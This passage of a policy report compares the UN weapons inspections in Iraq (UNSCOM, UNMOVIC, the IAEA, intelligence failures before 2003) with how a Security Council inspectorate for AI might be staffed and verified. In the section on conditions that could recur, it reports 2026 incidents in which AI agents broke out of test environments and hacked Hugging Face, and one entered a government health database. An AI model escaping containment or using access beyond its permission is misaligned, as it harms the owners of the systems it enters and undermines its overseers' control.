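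Ekeus had become more critical by July 2002, when he accused the United States and other powers of exploiting inspection teams for their own ends, including to track Saddam's movements, according to the Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. His accusation is more credible because he had led UNSCOM for six years and had often criticized Iraq. It supports the general charge of misuse but does not settle whether the antennas existed.

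Iraq had already stopped cooperating in October 1998, so the press reports did not end the inspections, but they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials and diplomats at the UN already doubted the inspection system would survive. Butler announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term.

The reports also showed that Iraq's complaints about spying had some basis. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, an interview with Scoblic (1999), Butler called Iraq's use of the issue "a travesty" because Iraq had never told the truth about its weapons. His argument applies to the scanners, which UNSCOM would not have needed if Iraq had been honest, but Iraqi deception does not justify collecting unrelated military communications.

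### UNMOVIC's reforms and what they cost

In January 1999 the Council set up a panel under Celso Amorim to decide how inspections could resume. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to use monitoring only to carry out Council resolutions. The panel also said that monitoring should become "if anything, more intrusive."

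UNMOVIC put its headquarters staff on fixed-term UN contracts. It also kept a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries and gave them short-term UN contracts when it needed them. All inspectors had several weeks of training, whereas UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days and everyone else none. UNMOVIC still accepted free reconnaissance flights, but it also bought commercial satellite images that showed details as small as 60 cm, so it could look at a site without asking a government for pictures.

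Jim Corcoran, a Canadian former intelligence officer, was the only person who received intelligence from governments for UNMOVIC. Findlay notes in his article for the Arms Control Association that Blix promised intelligence would flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. An agency could tell UNMOVIC where to look but would not get the inspectors' data in return.

Because of these rules, UNMOVIC kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Few people had produced biological or chemical agents in bulk or put them into weapons, and most of them came from a handful of countries. During the 2002 and 2003 inspections, the field teams and the analysts in New York competed for the same experienced people. But continuing to borrow experts from governments might not have solved the shortage, because governments had sent UNSCOM their best people in the early years and less experienced ones later.

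The loss of intelligence is harder to measure. Ritter writes that British intelligence shared less about its informants with UNMOVIC than it had with UNSCOM, because UNMOVIC would receive information but not give any in return. In January 2003 the British insisted that reports be carried to Iraq by hand and shown to very few people. Two inspectors had to fly to New York for a briefing before they could search a nuclear scientist's home in Baghdad. The precautions took time, but the search found about 3,000 documents.

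UNMOVIC's independence may not have been the main reason it received so little useful intelligence. Governments had little accurate information to give, and much of what they did supply in 2002 and 2003 was wrong. Hatt also thinks national agencies will always be reluctant to share secrets with an international body, and will often remove details from what they share or give it a political slant.

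Blix hoped Iraq would cooperate more under a rule that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but receive none in return. Iraq did let UNMOVIC into every site it asked to visit, but the threat of invasion explains that access at least as well as the rule does.

### Recruiting AI inspectors

An AI inspectorate would face a bigger pay gap than UNMOVIC did. Researchers working with the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research center at Uppsala University in Sweden, estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. UNMOVIC's annual budget after the war, about $12 million, would pay for four to 24 such engineers.

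People with less specialized training than senior engineers could do most of the work, such as counting chips, checking seals and watching exits. An inspectorate with 200 inspectors at $130,000 each and 20 senior engineers at $1 million each would spend $46 million a year on salaries. A levy of $46 on each of a million new AI chips would cover this and add only about 0.15% to the price of a $30,000 chip.

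Like UNSCOM's share of oil revenue, a levy on chip sales would free the inspectorate from asking governments for donations. It would also give the inspectorate a financial interest in those sales, which would be a conflict of interest if an agreement were meant to limit them. Governments could reduce this conflict by setting the budget in advance and putting any surplus into a reserve for years when sales fell.

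Keeping experts would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW limits most careers to seven years, which drives out experienced people. They also expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so long-serving inspectors would need regular retraining.

### Who inspects under past treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database covers 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used it to compare who carries out inspections:

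| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms in the database | 61 | 38 |
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty, or an existing outside body, inspects | 5% | 47% |

International bodies also ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. These figures show which arrangements governments agreed to, but not which worked best. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements that let governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare for an international body later.

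If the United States and China made an agreement with each other, they could avoid UNSCOM's problem by using inspectors who openly worked for their own governments instead of neutral ones. This was the arrangement under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Ritter, who was one of the American inspectors, says he knew of two proposals to use them to collect more intelligence, and that the CIA rejected both.

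When two countries inspect each other, each has a reason for restraint, because the other could retaliate against its inspectors or copy its methods. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States and could respond only by obstructing UNSCOM. An inspectorate that the Security Council imposed on one country would create the same imbalance, so it would need stricter rules about its staff than a reciprocal one.

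### Four ways to limit outside influence

| Option | Iraqi failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment with limits | UNMOVIC lost expertise when it stopped borrowing staff | Employers can question staff when they return |
| Long cooling-off periods | UNSCOM's experts briefed their governments after missions | Good engineers may refuse the job |
| Mixed national teams | One government controlled the intercepted messages from 1998 | More countries see the host's secrets |
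| Automated measurement | UNSCOM relied on governments for information and on inspectors to collect it | Someone may rig the equipment |

Companies or governments could lend engineers for a fixed period, with the inspectorate paying their salaries. Hatt recommends this for intelligence analysts, so that they know whom they work for. The engineers would have to stay away from the sites of their usual employer and its competitors. That would exclude most of them from inspecting leading AI companies, because those companies all compete with one another. They would be more useful at headquarters, where they could design tests and train inspectors without seeing any company's secrets.

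Cooling-off rules would stop inspectors from going straight back to an AI company or an intelligence agency. At the salaries above, a two-year ban could cost an engineer $1 million to $6 million in lost pay, so the inspectorate would probably have to compensate them. Their knowledge of a company's methods would lose value during the wait, but the ban would not stop an inspector from secretly passing on information or stealing model weights while still in the job.

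Recruiting inspectors from many countries would not be enough to make a team independent. UNSCOM had help from 40 to 50 countries, yet a few intelligence services decoded its recordings, and from 1998 the NSA controlled the recordings. On an AI team, American and Chinese inspectors would both need access to the same data and the right to examine each other's equipment. Each side would then have a chance to find an antenna that the other had hidden in a network monitor. The host would have to trust more people with its secrets, so this arrangement would work best when the equipment reported only agreed results.

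Automated measurement would give the inspectorate its own evidence and reduce its need for tips from national agencies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so inspectors could act without waiting for one government to accuse another. But if Gellman's sources were right, the American agencies hid their antennas in an automatic system of this kind. UNSCOM had relied on American technicians to build and maintain that system. An AI inspectorate would need its own engineers to take apart its monitoring equipment, including any supplied by the governments that fund it.

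## What did the inspectors report before the 2003 war, and what proved true?

UN inspectors found no evidence before the 2003 war that Iraq had revived its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programs, and the US-led teams that searched the country afterward found no stockpiles. But the inspectors also gave the Security Council a long list of old weapons that Iraq could not account for, and they never told the Council that Iraq had disarmed. The American and British governments treated the list as evidence that the weapons still existed.

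### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC and the IAEA inspected Iraq from 27 November 2002 until 17 March 2003, the day before they left. These totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*:

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites that inspectors had never visited before | 88 | 27 |

About 30% of UNMOVIC's inspections concerned missiles, 28% biological weapons and 22% chemical weapons, and mixed teams carried out the rest. The inspectors gave no notice, and UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003) reports that they saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew when they were coming. By the end of February they had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and screened three-quarters of them, and the results matched Iraq's declarations.

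Nuclear work can leave radioactive traces, which gave the nuclear inspectors an extra way to search. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), they drove about 8,000 km with radiation detectors and took samples from Iraq's main rivers. The river survey detected isotopes that Iraq was lawfully using in medicine. Because the survey could detect small amounts of radioactive material, the absence of any detected from weapons work was more informative.

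Interviews went less well. Inspectors asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. At first, the scientists whom the IAEA approached wanted an Iraqi observer in the room. Later they agreed to come alone but wanted the interviews taped. Only two spoke without an observer or a recording.

Apart from the Al Samoud 2 missiles, the inspectors' main find was empty chemical warheads for rockets. They found 12 in a bunker in January and two at a depot in Al Taji, where an Iraqi search commission had already reported four. Blix told the Council that these might be leftovers that Iraq had overlooked, or the tip of an iceberg. Iraq appeared to have made the undeclared warheads before 1990, according to UNMOVIC's report for March to May 2003, as summarized in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

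### "Unaccounted for" and "exists"

Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, gave the Council his first full assessment on 27 January. He said Iraq was cooperating on process, by letting inspectors into every site they chose, but not on substance. Its new 12,000-page declaration mostly reprinted earlier ones and contained no new evidence on the open questions. Iraq had also left out a table showing that it had imported 650 kg of bacterial growth media, and had renumbered the pages around the gap. Blix said Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today."

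American officials used the speech to support their case, RFE/RL (2003) reported. The next speech, by IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei, was less useful to them. He said his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace," as quoted in MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003).

By December 1998 the IAEA had removed Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material and had no unresolved disarmament issues, so in 2002 it mainly had to determine whether Iraq had resumed weapons work. UNMOVIC had to determine that too, but it also had about 100 older questions to resolve, many of them about weapons that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed in 1991.

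One of those questions concerned chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988. The Iraqi Air Force document that Iraq seized from an inspector in 1998 and handed over in 2002 recorded only 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Nobody had seen these bombs, and the gap between the two Iraqi records could mean that Iraq had hidden them, destroyed them, or kept bad records. Iraq said that the document was incomplete.

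Blix (2003) used this example in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* to explain what "unaccounted for" meant. He said "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but he did not exclude the possibility. France, China, Russia and Germany supported continued inspections at that meeting, according to the United Nations' *Iraq Cooperating with Disarmament Procedures, but Many Banned Weapons Remain Unaccounted For* (2003).

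On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq had become more active since the end of January. He welcomed its new initiatives but said they did not amount to the "immediate" cooperation that resolution 1441 required, as quoted in Scoop's *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain*. He said resolving the main issues would take "not years, nor weeks, but months," but the war began less than two weeks later.

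UNMOVIC did not always distinguish what was possible from what was probable. Iraq said it had made 8,445 liters of anthrax and destroyed what was left of it. UNSCOM had calculated from Iraq's production capacity that it could have made 22,000 to 39,000 liters. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq*, UNMOVIC's list of remaining tasks included a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 liters, which might still exist. This was much stronger than Blix's warning about the chemical bombs, and a reader could easily have taken it as a finding that Iraq had anthrax.

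### Aluminum tubes

The Iraq Survey Group later tested these claims. It had more than a thousand staff at its height and could question captured officials. Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, led it when it published its main report in 2004. The United States ran and largely paid for the group, so the group's findings are especially credible where they contradict American claims.

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The US government said they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Warrick (2003) reported in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* that President George W. Bush made this claim in two major speeches. Experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a good centrifuge and noted that the dimensions matched those of an artillery rocket Iraq already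 made.

IAEA inspectors examined Iraq's rocket work and its documents and found no sign that the aluminum tubes were meant for anything but rockets. They also looked for other things a centrifuge program would need. None of the magnets Iraq declared would have worked directly in a centrifuge bearing, and less than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked at the company that had replaced it. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that there was no indication Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges.

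The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets, and it found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear program after 1991. The inspectors had reached the same conclusion about the tubes before the war, mainly because they could visit the workshops and check whether the rest of a centrifuge program existed.

### Uranium from Niger

The British government said in a September 2002 dossier that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa, and Bush repeated the claim in January 2003. Several governments gave the IAEA documents describing an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001.

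The IAEA found that the documents were forgeries by comparing them with official correspondence from Niger, according to VOA's *ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger* (2003). Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter, dated October 2000, bore the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years, and they described the president's signature on another as "childlike."

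The IAEA said that the forged contract did not prove Iraq had never looked for uranium. The Butler review, a British inquiry, concluded in July 2004 that the government's statement was well founded. It relied on other intelligence about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999. Two months later, the Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991. Iraqi officials told the group that the 1999 visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The visit took place, but nobody has publicly shown that its purpose was to buy uranium.

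### Mobile biological laboratories

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trucks and railway cars. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on them. German intelligence passed on nearly a hundred reports from him but did not let American officers question him properly.

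Several governments had given UNMOVIC similar reports of sets of three trucks, with fermentors on one, mixing tanks on another, and equipment for processing and storing the product on the third. UNMOVIC called the reports reasonably consistent but had no direct access to the original sources. Several of the governments were probably passing on Curveball's account. If so, their agreement added little evidence. Iraq made the story more believable by admitting that it had considered mobile factories in the late 1980s and rejected them as impractical.

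The inspectors looked for places where such trucks could connect to water and power but found none. They could not rule out that the trucks existed, because thousands of ordinary ones used Iraq's roads and workers could have dismantled the equipment before inspections began. UNMOVIC planned to set up movable checkpoints, with helicopters and drones watching the surrounding traffic, but it ran out of time.

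After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency described as biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group examined them and concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen, which its army used to fill weather balloons. The group found no evidence of any mobile biological weapons plant. Curveball, the Iraqi defector who had described such plants, admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

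The inspectors' check on the alleged mobile factories was their least conclusive. By March 2003 they had good reason to doubt the claim, but they could not disprove it because such factories would have had no fixed location.

### Chemical stockpiles

American intelligence agencies estimated in October 2002 that Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it produced in the previous year. In his February presentation, Powell showed satellite images of a munitions depot and identified trucks there as decontamination vehicles, which he took as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.

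Blix replied that inspectors knew this depot, which Iraq had declared and would have expected them to visit. The two images were taken several weeks apart, so the movements they suggested could just as easily have been routine. Inspectors had also found conventional munitions at other sites where intelligence agencies had told them to expect something worse.

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found only a small number of old munitions. American troops kept finding more, and the New York Times reported in 2014 that they had recovered about 5,000 chemical munitions by 2011, all from before the 1991 war. Many were corroded, but some still injured soldiers. So a few of the weapons the inspectors had listed as missing did exist, but as scattered leftovers rather than the growing stockpile that American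 agencies had described.

### What the inquiries blamed

Four official inquiries examined these errors:

| Inquiry | Main report | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate Intelligence Committee | July 2004, with further reports to 2008 | American intelligence, and later how officials used it in public |
| Butler review | July 2004 | British intelligence |
| Robb–Silberman commission | March 2005 | American intelligence, but not how politicians used it |
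| Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot | July 2016 | Britain's decision to go to war and what followed |

Some of the errors came from a lack of good sources. The Senate committee found that after the inspectors left in 1998, the United States had no informants of its own in Iraq reporting on Iraqi weapons programs. American agencies had relied heavily on UNSCOM for information and had not found another source to replace it. The Robb–Silberman commission described how agencies ignored warnings about Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks used at one site, and analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The Butler review found similar weaknesses in Britain, where several important informants proved unreliable.

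Analysts also shared assumptions that led them to misread accurate information, which the Senate committee called "groupthink." Analysts expected Iraq to be hiding weapons because it had done so in 1991, so they read ambiguous purchases as suspicious and missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. According to the Robb–Silberman commission, American satellites had started photographing suspected chemical sites more often and so recorded more of the normal traffic, which analysts mistook for an increase in activity in 2002.

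Officials then presented the intelligence to the public with more certainty than it justified. In October 2002 the US government published a version of its secret intelligence estimate that left out many of the original's qualifications and disagreements. The British dossier said that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, but did not explain that the underlying report seemed to be about short-range battlefield weapons. The Butler review criticized that omission but found no deliberate distortion. Chilcot's inquiry concluded that the British government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

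The inquiries disagreed more about who was responsible for these faults than about the faults themselves. The Senate committee's 2004 report and the Robb–Silberman commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. Critics replied that analysts did not need explicit orders to know which conclusions were welcome. In 2008 a majority of the Senate committee found that Bush and other officials had made some claims the intelligence did not support, especially about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

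The Butler review also asked why the inspectors' results had made so little difference. It expressed surprise that British officials had not re-examined their intelligence in early 2003 as inspectors kept finding nothing. This failure was separate from the original mistakes. By February the agencies could test some of their sources, because inspectors had searched where those sources told them to look, but the agencies largely disregarded the results.

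### The burden of proof

Resolution 1441 put the burden on Iraq to declare its weapons or show that it had none. Blix said that Iraqi officials liked to claim the benefit of the doubt, like defendants in a criminal trial. He replied that UNMOVIC made no presumption about whether Iraq had prohibited weapons.

It made sense to expect Iraq to produce evidence, because it had the records and knew the people involved. Iraq could have done much more. It named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons program, while UNMOVIC's database had more than 325 people from the main complex alone. In February 2003, Iraq finally gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Blix said in the UN Security Council's *4768th meeting* (2003) that UNMOVIC had time to interview only a handful of the people on this and later lists.

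But Iraq could not have proved everything the Council asked it to. That same month it excavated what it said were the remains of 118 R-400 bombs. The remains helped confirm that Iraq had destroyed many of these bombs in 1991, but could not show how much biological agent had been inside them. Iraq also proposed chemical tests to measure how much anthrax and VX ingredients it had poured onto the ground. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could measure this after 12 years.

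The nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with HMX, a powerful explosive that has civilian uses but could also help detonate a nuclear weapon. Iraq said it had moved 32 tonnes of HMX for civilian use. The IAEA checked the paperwork and found traces of the explosive at the sites where Iraq said it had stored it, but no test could show how much Iraq had blown up there.

Iraqi scientists later told the Iraq Survey Group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened of him to admit it. This explained a discrepancy in Iraq's account of its anthrax. Disclosing the dumping might have resolved part of the anthrax question, but Saddam's government could not have disclosed it if it did not know what its scientists had done.

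UNMOVIC suggested that stronger monitoring could sometimes compensate for gaps in the historical record that Iraq could not fill. For example, inspectors could watch the fermentors needed to make more anthrax, even if they never learned what had happened to every liter already produced.

Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed was a good reason to continue inspections and keep some restrictions, but a much weaker reason to believe that it still had weapons. A country that had secretly destroyed its weapons and records would also have struggled to prove that it had disarmed.

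### How much the lack of finds should have counted

The disagreement in early 2003 depended partly on how likely inspectors were to find weapons if they existed. Suppose someone initially thought the probability of a hidden stockpile was *P*, and that inspectors had a probability *d* of finding it. After inspectors found nothing, that person should have lowered the estimate to

*P*(1 − *d*) / [*P*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *P*]

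The table applies this formula to two illustrative starting points.

| Chance that inspectors would find a stockpile | Estimate that started at 90% | Estimate that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |

Iraq's behavior in the 1990s gave people some reason to be almost certain that it had banned weapons, and to think it could easily fool inspectors. Someone who believed both would have learned almost nothing from hundreds of inspections. But the American estimate described hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent, and governments had told inspectors where to look. If the intelligence had been good, inspectors should have found something at many of those sites. It did lead them to old documents on uranium enrichment in one private home, but the other sites contained nothing prohibited. Even someone who thought Iraq was good at hiding weapons should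 have trusted the intelligence sources less after that.

### Did the inspections fail?

Those who thought the inspections had failed could point to Blix's own reports. In June 2003 he said the long list of unresolved items had not become any shorter. *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003), a report for a US government news service, emphasized that lack of progress. On this view, inspectors could enter any site in Iraq and still be unable to tell the Council whether the country had disarmed.

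The inspectors also missed some things. Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge parts and documents in his garden in 1991, and nobody found them before he gave them to the Americans in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group discovered small undeclared laboratories where Iraq's intelligence service had worked on poisons, and plans for missiles that would have flown far beyond 150 km. As far as anyone has established, UNMOVIC's presumption about anthrax was also wrong.

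The opposing view is that the inspections worked and governments overruled the inspectors. Inspectors in the 1990s destroyed most of the weapons Iraq had declared, along with the factories that could have replaced them. Their successors correctly reported that they saw no revived nuclear, chemical or biological program. They discredited two of the four American and British claims before the war and raised reasonable doubts about the other two. In July 2016 the Chilcot inquiry concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that most Security Council members had wanted inspections to continue.

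The second view has more evidence behind it, but "worked" is too strong a word for the chemical and biological inspections. The inspectors were good at testing specific allegations about tubes, documents and depots, but they could not establish that Iraq had nothing left anywhere, and Blix did not claim that they had. He later told Chilcot's inquiry that in February 2003 he, too, had thought Iraq might still have prohibited weapons. He had warned the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that it would be absurd to invade with 250,000 soldiers and find very little.

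The inspectors' mandate gave them no say over war, so they were overruled only in the sense that the United States and Britain chose not to wait for their conclusions. The two governments could not get the Security Council to authorize the invasion, and they did not ask the inspectors afterward to help test the claims they had made about Iraq's weapons. The American search units did not consult UNMOVIC in the first months after the invasion, and the Iraq Survey Group did not give UNMOVIC its interim report, according to UN News.

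### The military threat and its timetable

Blix acknowledged that Iraq had readmitted inspectors partly because of American pressure. According to the United Nations summary of the Council's meeting on 7 March 2003, some members argued that Iraq had taken its recent steps toward disarmament only because an attack was imminent. Blix expected further progress to depend on "continued outside pressure." The timing supports Blix and these members, since Iraq had refused all inspections for almost four years before American forces began to gather.

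But the same forces created a deadline unrelated to the inspectors' work. The United States and Britain did not want to keep a large army waiting in the desert into the summer. On 7 March they and Spain proposed giving Iraq until 17 March to show full cooperation. Chile suggested three more weeks, which the United States rejected. The IAEA thought it needed another two to three months to give credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its nuclear program, so it might have finished between mid-May and mid-June.

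Supporters of the invasion doubted that Iraq would have kept cooperating if the troops had gone home. They were probably right, but there were options besides invading in March and withdrawing. A smaller force could have stayed, or the Council could have set a later deadline tied to specific tasks, such as a set number of private interviews. Neither would have guaranteed agreement, because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam.

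More time for inspections might not have settled the chemical and biological questions. The Iraq Survey Group took more than a year to reach its main conclusions, even though it controlled the sites and Saddam could no longer punish witnesses. Blix's estimate of "months" for the main tasks therefore looks optimistic. The nuclear estimate was more realistic because the IAEA had fewer questions left and had already answered some of the most important ones.

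### Allegations of a secret AI training run

If an intelligence agency told an AI inspectorate about a secret training run, the inspectorate should publish the alleged site, dates and estimated FLOP so that others could check them, but withhold details that would expose the source. It should then report what it examined, what it found and what it could not yet check. It should use separate terms for evidence of a prohibited run, computing time the operator could not explain, and a lack of evidence either way. If several governments made the allegation, the inspectorate should ask whether they relied on the same informant. It should also state how likely its checks were to detect a run of a given size. For example, it might say that they had a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP at the site in the past month, but only a 20% chance of detecting one from the year before. It could support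 those figures by testing its methods on runs it already knew about, much as the IAEA's river survey detected lawful medical isotopes.

A lack of evidence would be harder to interpret for AI than it was in Iraq, because a secret training run could leave few traces once it was over. Suppose inspectors thought there was a 50% chance that a run had taken place. If their checks had a 90% chance of detecting it and found nothing, the estimate should fall to 9%. If the checks had only a 20% chance of detecting it, the estimate should fall only to 44%, and "no evidence found" would be an accurate but misleading summary. An inspectorate could reasonably express high confidence about what a monitored data center is computing now, but it should express much less about past runs at sites it was not monitoring. It should never certify that no copy of a model exists.

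## Would the Council create an inspectorate for AI, and for which states?

The Security Council has the legal power to create an inspectorate for AI, but its members' statements in 2026 give little reason to expect one. Any permanent member could veto inspections of itself or of a state it wanted to protect, and the United States and China, which lead AI development, are both permanent members. The Council could therefore impose inspections only on states that have no veto and that no permanent member would protect, and those states train few of the largest models.

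### Which conditions of 1991 could recur

Resolution 687 depended on a rare combination of circumstances.

| Condition in 1991 | Could it recur for AI? |
|---|---|
| Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the Council had found a breach of the peace the same day | Perhaps, if a government used AI in a major attack and others could prove it |
| Iraq had lost the war and needed a ceasefire | Only after another war |
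| All five permanent members voted for the resolution | Possibly, against a state with no powerful ally |
| A trade embargo was already in force | In part, because many states depend on imported AI chips |
| Coalition troops held part of southern Iraq | Possibly near a small state, but not inside a nuclear power |

Iraq was clearly responsible for invading Kuwait, but responsibility for an AI incident can be much less clear. The best-known incidents of 2026 also involved an American company. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database. If the Council treated such intrusions as a threat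 to peace, the obvious places to inspect would be in the United States, which could veto the inspections.

Control over chip exports is the nearest substitute for the embargo on Iraq. A state that wants more AI chips has a reason to admit inspectors, just as Iraq did because it wanted to resume its oil exports. But the United States and a few other governments, not the Council, control chip exports, and they can change their policy without its approval.

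Agreement among the permanent members is the hardest condition to predict. Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, argues that a world with several major powers may let the UN overcome some structural barriers to collective security. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes a Security Council paralyzed over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, which critics blame on increasing use of the veto.

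### The legal steps

The Council would need to take three steps, and national governments a fourth:

1. **Find a threat to peace.** Article 39 of the UN Charter does not require an attack or even a broken rule. In resolution 1540 (2004) the Council treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat without naming a state.
2. **Create a subsidiary body.** Article 29 lets the Council set up whatever bodies it needs, as it did with UNSCOM.
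3. **Impose binding duties.** Under Chapter VII the Council could order states to declare data centers, admit inspectors and preserve records. Article 103 gives these duties priority over a state's other treaties.
4. **Change national law.** Each government would need the power to open data centers that private companies own.

In September 2026, France made part of the case for bringing AI within the Council's responsibilities when it told the Council that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. The Council can also impose requirements on every state at once, as it did in Resolution 1540, which required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the Council gave the committee that follows up on those laws no inspectors.

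National laws would matter more than they did in Iraq, where the government owned most of the sites. A Council resolution binds states, so a company could refuse entry until its own government ordered it to comply. National law can also narrow an international duty, as the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under that law, the government must get a search warrant if a company does not consent to an inspection, the president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. An AI law with similar exceptions could keep inspectors out of the most important American data centers.

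### How the veto protects the United States and China

A resolution to inspect American data centers would fail even if the other fourteen members voted for it, because the United States would veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions about peaceful settlement, so an accused permanent member can still veto measures under Chapter VII.

Permanent members can also protect other states. In November 2017 Russia vetoed a longer mandate for investigators who had blamed its ally Syria for chemical attacks. In March 2024 it vetoed renewal of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Both mandates had expiry dates, so Russia could end them by blocking renewal. UNSCOM's mandate, like the embargo on Iraq, had no expiry date, so any permanent member could veto an attempt to end it.

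An AI mandate could copy that feature, and the Council has used a similar one for sanctions. In 2015 it agreed that UN sanctions on Iran would return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China said the step was invalid. But all five permanent members had to accept the procedure beforehand, and the United States and China would be unlikely to accept a rule that their rivals could use against them.

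The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could debate a refusal and recommend a response, but it could not compel anyone to open a data center to inspectors.

### What members said about AI from 2023 to 2025

At the Council's first meeting on the risks of AI, in July 2023, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse." The United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Russia questioned whether anyone knew enough about the risks to call AI a source of instability.

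At that meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA as one possible model. He reminded the Council of this on 19 December 2024. According to an automatic UN transcript, he described a body that would administer internationally agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance." He did not say that it should inspect data centers.

The United States was more open to international rules in 2024 than it later became. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Security Council's December meeting and said the United States was working to mobilize a collective response. His examples included voluntary watermarks on AI-generated content and a network of national institutes that would set benchmarks for safety testing. Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial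 Intelligence in Conflicts*.

Under President Donald Trump, the United States changed its position and rejected global governance of AI at the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on the risks and benefits of AI for international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. France was the only permanent member to support it.

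### The meetings of September and November 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Xinhua's Chinese-language report gives the positions of all five permanent members, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds details about four of them.

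| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global system of AI governance |
| United Kingdom | Governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and prepare better for accidents |
| China | States should strengthen regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
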